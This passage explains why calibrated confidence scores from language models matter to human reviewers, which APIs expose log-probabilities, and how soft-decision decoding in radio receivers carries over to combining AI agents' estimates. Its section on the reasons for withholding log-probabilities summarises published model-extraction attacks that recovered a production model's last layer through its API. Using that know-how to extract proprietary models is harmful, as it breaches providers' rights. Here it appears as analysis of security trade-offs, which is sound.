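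A pharmacist who can't see the scores knows at most that 90.4% of the drafts are correct. Checking a random draft costs 1 and prevents an average loss of 0.77, so the pharmacist does best to check none and lose 768. Seeing the scores therefore saves 440. The example assumes that the scores are perfectly calibrated, but not that they discriminate unusually well. Their AUROC is 0.85, at the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in most published results on factual questions.

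The saving depends on how much an error costs:

| Cost of a missed error | Check none | Check all | Follow the scores | Saving from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 1,000 | 192 | 0 |
| 8 | 768 | 1,000 | 328 | 440 |
| 20 | 1,920 | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |
| 60 | 5,760 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The scores change the decision only when an error costs between 2.5 and 50. Below that range, even the doubtful drafts aren't worth checking, and above it, even the safest ones are. The scores save the most, about 633, when an error costs about 10.4, because checking everything and checking nothing are then equally good options for a pharmacist without scores.

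Calibrated scores never raise the expected cost, since the pharmacist could always ignore them. But producing them can cost more than they save. In the main example they save 0.44 per draft, so a scoring method that costs half as much per draft as a check would lose money.

Most checks miss some errors. If a check catches a fraction r of them, it is worthwhile when r(1 − p)L > C. With r = 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.844, and checking the 200 doubtful drafts brings the total cost to 456, a saving of 312. If the check is another model that makes the same mistakes, r is close to zero and even perfect confidence scores save nothing.

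### When the scores are wrong

Miscalibration costs money only when it moves an output to the wrong side of the threshold t = 1 − C/L. If the reviewer makes the wrong choice, an output with a true probability p costs L|p − t| more than it should. This extra cost is 2.2 for each doubtful draft that goes unchecked and 0.84 for each safe draft that the pharmacist checks needlessly.

The next table keeps the true probabilities at 0.98 and 0.60 and the error cost at 8, and changes only the scores the pharmacist sees.

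| Scores shown to the pharmacist | Drafts checked | Total cost | Saving compared with no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on the safe drafts, 0.60 on the doubtful ones | The 200 doubtful ones | 328 | 440 |
| 0.99 and 0.80 | The 200 doubtful ones | 328 | 440 |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | None | 768 | 0 |
| 0.85 and 0.50 | All 1,000 | 1,000 | −232 |
| 0.60 on 200 drafts chosen at random, 0.98 on the rest | 200 at random | 814 | −46 |
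| 0.60 on 200 of the safe drafts, 0.98 on the rest | 200 safe ones | 936 | −168 |

Mild overconfidence does no harm here, but slightly more eliminates the saving. Underconfidence makes the scores worse than having none, because the pharmacist checks 800 drafts unnecessarily. Recalibration on labelled drafts can repair the scores in the second, third and fourth rows, which still separate the two groups, but it can't recover the doubtful drafts in the last two rows, where the scores no longer do.

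Current models can be this overconfident. In Sánchez's document search, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on about 81% of the answers it rated at 90% or more. With the costs above, a reviewer who believed those ratings would check none of these answers, although the expected loss on each was about 1.5. The test had some grading mistakes, but checking the whole group would still have been worthwhile if the true error rate was above 12.5%.

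A pharmacist who checks nothing also never learns that the scores of 0.99 and 0.90 are wrong. Checking 50 drafts at random would cost 50 and prevent errors worth about 38, a net cost of 12. It would turn up about five errors, compared with the one or two that the scores imply. Fifty drafts are too few to correct the scores precisely, but a gap that large would be a reason to label more.

### What providers expose

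Most commercial models run on the provider's computers, and other programs reach them through an application programming interface (API), so a developer can compute a model's confidence only from what the provider returns. An endpoint is a particular model served by a particular provider.

In December 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues surveyed the 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to the models of more than 60 providers (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). They sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request, including all the available models from xAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. These endpoints gave log-probabilities for the 5, 8 or 20 most probable tokens, depending on the provider. The survey counted endpoints rather than traffic, so it doesn't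 show what share of actual use goes through endpoints that return log-probabilities.

Access to log-probabilities has narrowed on the most capable models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, and Kumar and colleagues agree that Anthropic never offered them and that Google withdrew them in the Gemini 3 line. Kumar and colleagues report that OpenAI removed them from its reasoning models, but Hsiao says their availability on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 depends on the configuration.

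OpenAI's documentation reconciles the two accounts. According to *Using GPT-5.4*, log-probabilities are available on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only when the developer sets the reasoning effort to "none", which is the default. Requesting them at any other setting produces an error. *Using GPT-6* gives the same restriction for the newer family, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they return no log-probabilities.

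The table combines Hsiao's survey of models with OpenAI's guides.

| Model | Token log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, up to 20 tokens per position |
| o1, GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning off, up to 5 tokens |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, up to 20 tokens |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Withdrawn |
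| All Claude models | Never offered |

Google withdrew log-probabilities soon after promoting them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025 as a way to build more reliable applications. Hsiao dates their removal to Gemini 3.1 Pro in one place and to Gemini 3.0 Pro in another. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, likely explains the discrepancy. It reports that the preview versions of both models returned log-probabilities until the day of the post, when both began to reject the request. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, could not get them from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

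A program can also lose its confidence scores without an error message. Anthropic lets developers use requests written for OpenAI's software with Claude, but its September 2025 documentation lists the log-probability field as ignored. A July 2026 version states that Anthropic's interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. A developer who moved the hospital's order program from GPT-4.1 to Claude might therefore get working answers with no confidence scores. If the program treated a missing score as a high one, it would stop sending drafts to the pharmacist.

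*GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a similar gap. A developer was using log-probabilities as a confidence for classification labels, but they came back empty whenever the developer turned on structured outputs, a setting that makes a model answer in a fixed format. Downstream programs often need that format to read the answer. One post doesn't establish how common the problem was, but the order program would face the same choice between a readable dose and a confidence in it. Later components can also discard a confidence that the provider supplied.

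### Which methods become unusable

Without log-probabilities, a developer can't compute the probability of an answer, its token entropy, P(True) in its usual form, or the version of semantic entropy that weights answers by their probabilities. Developers can't use probes either, because no frontier provider's API returns activations. When Kumar and colleagues tested commercial models on clicking tasks, they had to drop all 13 methods that read logits, activations or attention.

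They could still compare repeated answers, compare answers to slightly altered prompts or images, or ask the model how confident it is. On the open-weight models, none of these methods had matched a probe on average. Hsiao argues that stated confidence has become the better signal when recent GPT models judge other models' outputs, so the loss may be smaller for that use.

Generating repeated answers also costs more than using log-probabilities, which come from computation the provider has already done. If each draft dose costs 0.05 to generate, a twentieth of the cost of a pharmacist's check, then five extra samples for each of 1,000 drafts would cost 250. That is more than half of the 440 that perfect scores would save.

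An interface can also break a method by limiting how many token probabilities it returns. The multiple-choice method of Ye and colleagues compares the probabilities of six option letters, so an interface that returns only five probabilities omits at least one of them. The omission hardly matters when the model is confident, but when it is uncertain, the missing probability could be large enough to change the score.

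Developers who use GPT-5.4 have to choose between reasoning and log-probabilities. They could let the model answer a question with reasoning on, then paste the answer into a second request with reasoning off, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "True", or P(True). That probability would come from the model in its weaker configuration, and P(True) is often poorly calibrated after post-training, so developers would have to test it on labelled answers before using it.

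Log-probabilities can also show when a provider has changed a model without announcing it. This matters for calibration because a correction fitted to the old version may be wrong for the new one. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send an endpoint the letter "x" and record the log-probabilities of the first output token. These vary a little between identical requests, partly because of other users' traffic, so the team compares averages over two sets of requests. They shuffle the requests between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed.

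In tests on 290 deliberately altered versions of five open-weight models, this method separated changed from unchanged models with an AUROC of 0.915. Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and comparing sampled text reached 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, compared with $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with sampled text. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes much smaller changes to a model, was hard to detect with any of the three methods.

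Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. They could not confirm the changes independently. Of the four providers they reported contacting, two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one said it makes changes regularly. Almost all of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. If this rate is typical, a developer who refits a calibration once a year should expect the model to change about once between fits.

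### Extraction, imitation and private prompts

The providers' error messages give no reason for the restrictions. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote one that says only that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, and Google's is no more informative. Outsiders therefore have to infer the reasons from published attacks and the providers' commercial interests.

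Model extraction, in which outsiders work out secret parts of a model from its outputs, is the best-documented risk. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the complete last layer, which turns the final activation vector into logits, from two small OpenAI models for less than $20. It also found the length of that vector in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated the same length at about 4,096 numbers. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make such attacks harder.

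The attacks recovered one layer of the model and a fact about its size, but they did not produce a working copy. They also do not fully explain the later restrictions, because both companies kept selling log-probabilities after the papers appeared. OpenAI offered them on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and Google launched them on Vertex AI three months later. Concern about extraction may have contributed to the withdrawal of log-probabilities from newer models, but the companies had evidently judged for a year or more that they could manage the risk.

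A coarse score would reveal far less while keeping most of the value for a reviewer. If the provider returned one confidence per answer, rounded to one of ten equal bands, the score would reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per answer, whereas an API that returns log-probabilities sends up to 20 precise numbers for every token. The pharmacist with a threshold of 0.875 would lose nothing on drafts outside the band from 0.8 to 0.9. Inside it, the loss would be at most 8 × 0.075 = 0.6 per draft, less than the cost of a check. Reviewers for whom errors are very harmful have thresholds close to 1, so narrower bands around high confidences would suit them.

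Competitors can also use log-probabilities to imitate a model through distillation, which means training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The smaller model learns more per example from a list of probabilities than from the chosen token alone, because the list also shows how likely the alternatives were. A provider that spent heavily on training therefore has a commercial reason to return only text. This protection is limited, since competitors can still train on the text. A single banded score for the whole answer would add little to what they can learn from the text.

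Privacy is another concern. Chauvin and colleagues note that earlier researchers used log-probabilities to reconstruct the prompt behind an output. A prompt can contain confidential instructions from the company that built the application, so returning detailed probabilities to its users could expose them. Again, one score per answer should reveal much less than a list of probabilities for every token.

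Providers may also have a technical reason to withhold token probabilities for reasoning models. Once the written reasoning has arrived at a dose of 1 gram, the model may be almost certain to write "1 gram" as its answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The answer's token probabilities would then mostly measure how well the answer matches the reasoning. The probabilities of the reasoning tokens might be more informative, but a provider that hides the reasoning would be unlikely to release them.

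For these models, a calibrated score computed by the provider could be more useful than the missing log-probabilities. The provider has the activations, and running the probes of Subramani and colleagues took a negligible fraction of the time needed to generate an output. The score would be calibrated on the provider's own test questions, so it could be miscalibrated for antibiotic doses at one hospital. The hospital could correct it by counting how often the answers in each score range were right.

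Customers would still have to trust that the provider had computed the score honestly and had not changed the model behind it. A provider could give auditors access to raw log-probabilities or activations under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then test the published score on fresh questions and repeat the test after each update. This would protect the provider's secrets better than open access, but customers would depend on the auditors to notice changes they could otherwise detect themselves for a few cents a year.

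### Would users misread the scores?

A raw token probability of 0.95 looks like a 95% chance of being right, but on a post-trained model it often isn't. A provider could reasonably worry that users would trust such numbers too much. But users who see no score still form a belief about how reliable an answer is, and that belief may also be wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they took from its token probabilities on the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap is how much further people's estimates are from the model's actual accuracy than the model's internal confidence is. The discrimination gap is how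 much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. These explanations left out information the model had about its likely errors. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to express more or less certainty. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This is evidence against withholding confidence to protect users, because users misjudged the model without it. It is weaker evidence for showing them raw probabilities, because the experiments changed the wording of explanations, and people may respond differently to a percentage, particularly an overconfident one.

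The concern that people will misread raw probabilities therefore supports giving them a calibrated score, or wording based on one, instead. Either would require access to some internal confidence signal. An outside developer could have matched the wording of GPT-4.1's explanations to its token probabilities, but can't do this for GPT-6 Astra. For that model, the developer would have to rely on repeated answers or stated confidence, or ask the provider to match the wording.

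The risk also applies mainly to people. The way 0.95 looks doesn't affect how an order program uses it, and the program's developer can recalibrate the scores beforehand. A provider could show ordinary users a calibrated phrase and still give developers a number.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not expressly require providers to supply a confidence for each output. Articles 13 to 15 set out duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. These figures describe the system's performance in general.

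Article 13 concerns transparency towards deployers, the organisations that use a system. The instructions must state the accuracy at which the provider tested the system and what circumstances could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. These figures are more detailed than one overall number, but they still describe groups of cases rather than individual ones. Article 13 also requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

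Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring a confidence score for each output. It requires systems to be designed so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. A lawyer could argue that a pharmacist can't do this effectively with 500 drafts and no indication of which are doubtful. But the article requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate, and doesn't say that they must include a probability. A provider could therefore argue that clear instructions, staff training and a way to reject any draft are enough. The provider's reading fits the text better, though the argument for a confidence score is stronger where errors are serious and overseers have no other way to find them.

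If the hospital's system were high-risk, its provider could meet the explicit duty on accuracy by declaring that 90.4% of its draft doses are correct. With the costs in the earlier example, a pharmacist relying on that figure would check none of the 1,000 drafts, although 200 of them contain 80 of the 96 expected errors.

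## How communication receivers pass soft information

Communications engineers have worked on the loss of confidence information between components since the 1960s. In a radio receiver, one stage measures the incoming signal and one or more later stages correct errors. If each stage passes on only its best guess, the next can't distinguish a near-certain guess from a coin flip, just as the pharmacist can't distinguish safe doses from doubtful ones without scores. Many receivers therefore pass on a graded measure of reliability with each guess, and engineers can calculate how much this helps.

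### Noise and error-correcting codes

Suppose a spacecraft transmits each bit as a pulse, +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. Noise in the receiver adds a random amount to each pulse, so a +1 might arrive as 1.3, as 0.2 or occasionally as −0.1. The path from transmitter to receiver is called a noisy channel. In the standard model, the added amounts follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ².

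An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols so that the receiver can correct some errors. The simplest code repeats each bit. With three copies, a majority vote corrects any single error. More efficient codes add check symbols that depend on several bits. For example, the spacecraft could send two symbols followed by their product. Only four sequences, called code words, are then possible: (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1). If the receiver reads anything else, at least one symbol is wrong.

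The Hamming distance between two code words is the number of positions in which they differ, and a code's minimum distance d is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its code words. A decoder that works only with +1s and −1s can correct any pattern of fewer than d/2 errors, because the true code word is still the closest to the received word. The product code has d = 2, so such a decoder can detect a single error but not locate it.

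MIT OpenCourseWare's *Viterbi Decoding of Convolutional Codes* describes a basic receiver in which a circuit compares each voltage with a threshold and passes a 0 or a 1 to the decoder. This is called a hard decision. Voltages of 0.1 and 1.5 both become a 1, although 0.1 is barely evidence for a 1.

### The log-likelihood ratio

A soft receiver passes on the log-likelihood ratio of each bit instead. This is the logarithm of how much more probable the measured voltage y is if the transmitter sent +1 than if it sent −1. In Gaussian noise the two probabilities are proportional to exp(−(y−1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(y+1)²/2σ²), so

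$$L=\log\frac{P(y\mid +1)}{P(y\mid -1)}=\frac{(y+1)^2-(y-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2y}{\sigma^2}$$

If both bits were equally likely beforehand, L is the log odds that the bit is a 1. Otherwise, the receiver adds the prior log odds to L. Hagenauer explains in the 1997 tutorial *The Turbo Principle* that the sign of the log odds is the hard decision and the size is its reliability. With σ² = 0.5, a voltage of 0.1 gives L = 0.4, or a 60% chance of a 1, and a voltage of 1.5 gives L = 6, or a 99.8% chance.

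Hard decisions can turn good evidence into a wrong answer. Suppose a receiver has three independent readings of the same bit, and 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand. Two readings favour 1 with a probability of 0.6 each, and the other favours 0 with a probability of 0.95. A majority vote on the hard decisions gives 1. Adding the log odds gives

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}+\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}+\log\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 0.41+0.41-2.94\approx -2.13$$

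which corresponds to a probability of about 0.11 that the bit is a 1. When readings like these occur, the majority vote is wrong about 89% of the time.

### What a hard decision costs

A decoder can use the same addition to compare whole code words. Suppose the spacecraft uses the product code and the three voltages are −0.1, 0.75 and 0.625. With σ² = 0.5, the log-likelihood ratios are −0.4, 3.0 and 2.5. The hard decisions give (−1, +1, +1), which is not a code word, and three of the four code words each differ from it in one position.

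The decoder uses the soft values to decide between code words. For each code word, it multiplies every ratio by the corresponding +1 or −1 and adds the results. The probability of a code word is proportional to the exponential of half this sum.

| Code word | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 5.1 | 83% |
| −1, +1, −1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| −1, −1, +1 | −0.1 | 6% |
| +1, −1, −1 | −5.9 | 0.3% |

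The first code word wins because it disagrees only with the reading that was close to zero.

Engineers measure the benefit of soft decoding by how much less signal power a link needs for the same error rate. In Gaussian noise, the saving is usually given as about 2 decibels (dB). Decibels are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio, so 2 dB is a factor of about 1.58, and a spacecraft whose receiver makes hard decisions would need about 58% more signal power.

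Open Research Institute's *Upgrading a Hard-Decision Viterbi Decoder to Soft-Decision* (2025), which describes work on a digital voice modem, gives the gain from soft decisions as 2 to 3 dB. That range is reasonable, because the theoretical gain is 1.96 dB for very weak signals and approaches 3 dB as the noise becomes negligible. In simulations, the gain for the family of codes this modem uses is close to 2 dB at practical error rates.

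A receiver needs only a few bits per reading to keep most of this gain. With three bits it can record the sign and four grades of reliability. The table gives the calculated loss relative to unlimited precision for a very weak signal. The calculation assumes evenly spaced thresholds, one noise standard deviation apart for four levels and half that for eight.

| Bits per reading | Levels | Loss | Extra power needed |
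|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard decision) | 2 | 1.96 dB | 57% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.54 dB | 13% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.17 dB | 4% |

For stronger signals, the loss with eight levels is still under 0.25 dB, so finer readings can add very little. Many practical decoders use three bits, which gives eight levels.

### Marking doubtful symbols for the next decoder

A receiver with two layers of decoding can also lose information between them. Forney (1965), in *Concatenated Codes*, proposed building long codes out of two shorter ones because a single long code was too hard to decode. An inner decoder turns each short block of received bits into one larger symbol, and an outer decoder corrects the symbols that the inner one got wrong. Forney acknowledged that when the inner decoder makes a hard decision, it discards everything about the block except which inner code word was most likely.

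Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo give an example of the information lost when an inner decoder passes on only its decoded symbol. One received block may differ from an inner code word in a single bit, while another is almost halfway between two code words. The outer decoder receives one symbol for each block and treats the two symbols as equally reliable.

The inner decoder can do better by marking a doubtful symbol as an erasure, a position whose value is unknown. Erasures are easier to correct than errors because the decoder knows where they are. ten Brink (2015), in *Iterative Detection and Decoding*, illustrates this with repetition codes. Five copies of a bit can survive four erasures, because one remaining copy is enough, but only two errors. In general, a code with minimum distance d can correct t errors and s erasures together whenever

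$$2t+s<d$$

Suppose any two words of a code differ in at least d places, and s positions of the received word are erased. If the receiver ignores those positions, the code words still differ in at least d − s places, so the correct word remains the closest match as long as fewer than (d − s)/2 of the remaining symbols are wrong. An error therefore uses up as much of the code's ability to correct as two erasures.

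*Generalized minimum distance decoding* (Forney, 1966) introduced a decoding method that uses this difference. The inner decoder gives each symbol a reliability, for example based on how far the received block was from the chosen code word. The outer decoder makes several attempts, first erasing no symbols and then erasing more and more of the least reliable ones. It keeps the result that best fits the received signal, weighted by reliability.

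Suppose the outer code has ten symbols and a minimum distance of 5, and the inner decoder gets three symbols wrong. Without reliabilities, the outer decoder isn't guaranteed to succeed, since 2 × 3 = 6 is more than 5. If the two least reliable symbols are both wrong, erasing them leaves one error and two erasures, and 2 + 2 = 4 is less than 5. If they are both correct, erasing them makes things worse by leaving three errors and two erasures, so reliabilities help only if they distinguish wrong symbols from correct ones.

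Generalized minimum-distance decoding doubles the number of transmission errors that the two layers are guaranteed to correct. If the inner code has minimum distance d and the outer code has minimum distance D, decoding with hard decisions between the layers is guaranteed to succeed when there are fewer than dD/4 errors. Generalized minimum-distance decoding raises that limit to dD/2.

### Decoders that return reliabilities

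An erasure mark is still a coarse signal. The outer decoder could do more with a log-likelihood ratio for every bit, but this requires an inner decoder that accepts and produces soft values.

The Viterbi algorithm, a standard decoding method since the late 1960s, accepts soft values but in its basic form outputs only bits. It works on convolutional codes, in which the encoder calculates each transmitted symbol from the latest bit and a few earlier ones. The earlier bits held in memory are the encoder's state, and each possible message corresponds to a path through these states. A 1,000-bit message has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible paths, and the algorithm avoids checking them all by keeping only the most likely path into each state at every step. At the end it returns the most likely path overall, but not how much more likely that path was than the alternatives.

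The BCJR algorithm, named after Bahl, Cocke, Jelinek and Raviv, who published it in 1974, adds up the probabilities of paths instead of discarding the weaker ones. It uses three quantities. α<sub>k</sub>(s) is the joint probability of being in state s after step k and of the signal received up to then. β<sub>k</sub>(s) is the probability of the signal received afterwards, given state s. γ<sub>k</sub>(s′, s) is the probability of moving from state s′ to state s at step k and receiving the signal measured there, including any prior evidence about the bit. One pass forward and one pass backward give

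$$\alpha_k(s)=\sum_{s'}\alpha_{k-1}(s')\,\gamma_k(s',s)\qquad \beta_{k-1}(s')=\sum_{s}\gamma_k(s',s)\,\beta_k(s)$$

The soft output for bit u<sub>k</sub> compares all the paths on which the bit is +1 with all those on which it is −1:

$$L(\hat u_k)=\log\frac{\sum_{u_k=+1}\alpha_{k-1}(s')\,\gamma_k(s',s)\,\beta_k(s)}{\sum_{u_k=-1}\alpha_{k-1}(s')\,\gamma_k(s',s)\,\beta_k(s)}$$

In the product code, the two code words that start with +1 have a combined probability of about 84%, so the soft output for the first symbol is log(0.836/0.164) ≈ 1.63. The reading alone gave −0.4. The decoder has corrected the symbol from −1 to +1, and its soft output also conveys the 16% chance that this correction is wrong.

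Hoeher, Robertson and colleagues treat algorithms of this kind as the first step towards turbo decoding, and sum up the principle as "don't make hard decisions". The full calculation takes a lot of computation, so practical decoders often approximate it. Hagenauer shows that keeping only the largest term in each sum turns BCJR into two runs of the Viterbi algorithm, one forwards and one backwards.

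### Turbo decoding

Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes in 1993. The transmitter encodes the same data twice, the second time after shuffling the order of the bits, and the receiver has a soft decoder for each encoding. The two decoders take turns, and each uses the other's output as prior evidence. For every bit, a decoder's output is the sum of three parts:

$$L_{\text{out}}=\frac{2y}{\sigma^2}+L_{\text{prior}}+L_{\text{extrinsic}}$$

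The first part comes from the channel reading of the bit, and the second from the other decoder. The third, the extrinsic information, is what this decoder computes about the bit from all the other bits, using the structure of its code. Only this third part goes to the other decoder.

Hagenauer works through a small case with four data symbols in a square. The transmitter also sends the product of each row and of each column as a check symbol. The receiver obtains these log-likelihood ratios:

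| | Left | Right | Row check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Bottom | 4.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Column check | 2.0 | −2.5 | |

Hard decisions would make all four data symbols +1, which contradicts the checks on the bottom row and the right column.

The row decoder runs first. The top left symbol must equal the product of its neighbour (1.5) and the row check (1.0). A product can be no more reliable than its weaker factor, so Hagenauer takes the smaller of the two sizes, 1.0, and multiplies the signs. This approximation somewhat overstates the product's reliability. The ratios 1.5 and 1.0 correspond to probabilities of 0.82 and 0.73, so the product is +1 with probability 0.65, which gives an exact value of 0.60.

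The column decoder then adds the row decoder's extrinsic values to the received ones. The bottom left symbol's value, for example, falls from 4.0 to 3.0. Combining this value with the column check of 2.0 gives new evidence of 2.0 about the top left symbol. The table shows the results for all four symbols.

| Symbol | Received | From the row | From the column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
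| Top right | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Bottom left | 4.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Bottom right | 1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 |

The bottom right symbol has changed to −1, and all four checks now hold. A hard-decision decoder could also have found this error, because only that symbol lies in both the failed row and the failed column. But it could not have reported a confidence level for each symbol.

For the next round, the column decoder returns 2.0 to the row decoder for the top left symbol, not the total of 3.5. The row decoder already has the other 1.5, which consists of the channel reading and its own contribution. If it received the total and treated it as new evidence, it would count that 1.5 twice.

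Counting the same evidence repeatedly creates false certainty. Suppose the only evidence about a bit is one reading that favours 1 with a probability of 0.6, or log odds of 0.41. If two decoders kept passing their totals back and forth, and each added the reading again, the log odds would rise by 0.41 every time. After ten counts, the log odds would be 4.05 and the stated probability 98%, but the bit would be 1 in only 60% of such cases.

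Passing on only extrinsic information prevents this completely in the first round, but not in later ones. In the small square, evidence about the top left symbol can travel to the top right, down to the bottom right, across to the bottom left and back to its source. Hagenauer notes that the growing correlation makes later rounds less useful. Practical turbo codes delay the problem by shuffling thousands of bits at once, so evidence usually takes many steps to return.

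Turbo codes with blocks of ten thousand to a million bits came within about 0.5 dB of the Shannon limit, the lowest power at which any code of the same rate can be reliable. That figure is for codes in which about half the symbols are redundant, at an error rate of one bit in 100,000. In 1997, no analysis could yet bound the error rate of a given turbo code after a given number of decoding rounds, so engineers relied on simulations.

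The same exchange works between stages that do different jobs. In another of Hagenauer's examples, an echo adds each symbol to the next, and an equalizer tries to separate them before an outer decoder corrects errors. For a symbol whose true value is +1, the equalizer first produces a log-likelihood ratio of −2.0, which is an 88% probability of the wrong value. The outer decoder returns extrinsic evidence of +3.0, and the equalizer's second pass produces +1.0, which has the correct sign.

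Soft values also limit the damage when an early stage is wrong. A base station that receives several phones at once can estimate one phone's symbol and subtract it from the signal before decoding another's. If the symbol is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, subtracting a full +1 leaves an average squared error of 1.6, which is worse than the 1.0 from subtracting nothing. Subtracting the expected value, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, leaves 0.96. Wrong decisions usually have low reliability, so they contribute little to what the station subtracts.

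### When soft decoding works

All these methods depend on conditions that engineers can often arrange on a radio link but that components of an AI system may not meet. The receiver needs a roughly correct model of the noise, because the ratio 2y/σ² is only as accurate as the value of σ². Suppose interference had affected the reading in the earlier example that favoured 0 with a probability of 0.95, and the probability should have been only 0.6. The log odds would then be +0.41 instead of −2.13, and the majority vote would have been right.

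Small errors in the noise estimate often do little harm. If every ratio is too large by the same factor, a decoder that only compares equally likely code words still makes the same choice. In simulations with eight-level readings, a 20% error in the receiver's amplification made no significant difference. The error matters more when a decoder combines the ratios with prior evidence, or when a later stage uses the output as a probability.

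Errors also have to be approximately independent, since otherwise the log odds don't add. Five readings that each give a 60% probability of a 1 combine to give 88% if their noise is independent, but only 60% if all five are copies of one measurement. Real channels often have bursts of noise that damage many neighbouring symbols. Forney describes a remedy called interlacing, in which the transmitter sends the first symbol of each of n blocks, then the second symbol of each, and so on. A burst no longer than n symbols then damages at most one symbol in any block.

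The numbers a decoder combines must share a scale and refer to the same bit. Suppose one antenna measures a voltage of +0.5 with a noise variance of 1, and another measures −0.5 with a variance of 0.25. The voltages cancel, but the log-likelihood ratios are +1 and −4, which add to −3 and give a probability of about 95% that the bit is 0. A decoder that added the voltages, or added one antenna's voltage to the other's ratio, would get the wrong probability.

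Finally, soft values improve decoding only if the transmission contains redundancy. If the spacecraft sends each bit once without a code, no other symbol carries evidence about it. The receiver's best guess is a 1 whether the ratio is 0.4 or 4, so the hard decision is already optimal. A code that is too weak for the noise also fails, however finely the receiver grades its readings. In both cases, the soft values can still help if the receiver has a channel back to the transmitter to request the doubtful blocks again.

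## When probabilities from AI components can be combined in the same way

Log odds from AI components can be added like a receiver's readings, but the sum must count any evidence that the components share only once. Suppose several components assess the same claim. All of them see shared evidence S, and component i also sees private evidence U<sub>i</sub>. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the probability of the claim given S alone, p<sub>i</sub> the probability that component i reports, and ℓ(p) the log odds of p. The combined probability p satisfies

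$$\ell(p)=\ell(p_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell(p_i)-\ell(p_0)\bigr]$$

Each bracket measures how far private evidence moved one component's estimate from the shared starting point. It is the log-likelihood ratio of that evidence, and these ratios add if the private evidence is conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the claim is true, one component's evidence doesn't help predict another's. The brackets correspond to the extrinsic information that turbo decoders exchange.

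*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested the formula on language models monitoring a machine that is faulty half the time. Three agents each see the result of a shared inspection, which is right 75% of the time, and a private sensor reading, which is right 70% of the time. Suppose the inspection indicates a fault and all three sensors indicate none. Each agent then correctly reports a 56% chance of a fault. Averaging the reports gives 56%, and adding their log odds gives 68%. The formula counts the inspection only once and gives the true probability, 19%.

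Chu and Shen ran all 32 patterns of readings through two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. The formula recovered the exact probability every time. With the 75% inspection, the formula's average logarithmic score was 0.398 (lower is better), compared with 0.638 for the plain sum. Always reporting 50% would score 0.693, so the plain sum wasted most of the evidence. The formula needs p<sub>0</sub>, which they obtained by asking the model for a forecast from the shared evidence alone.

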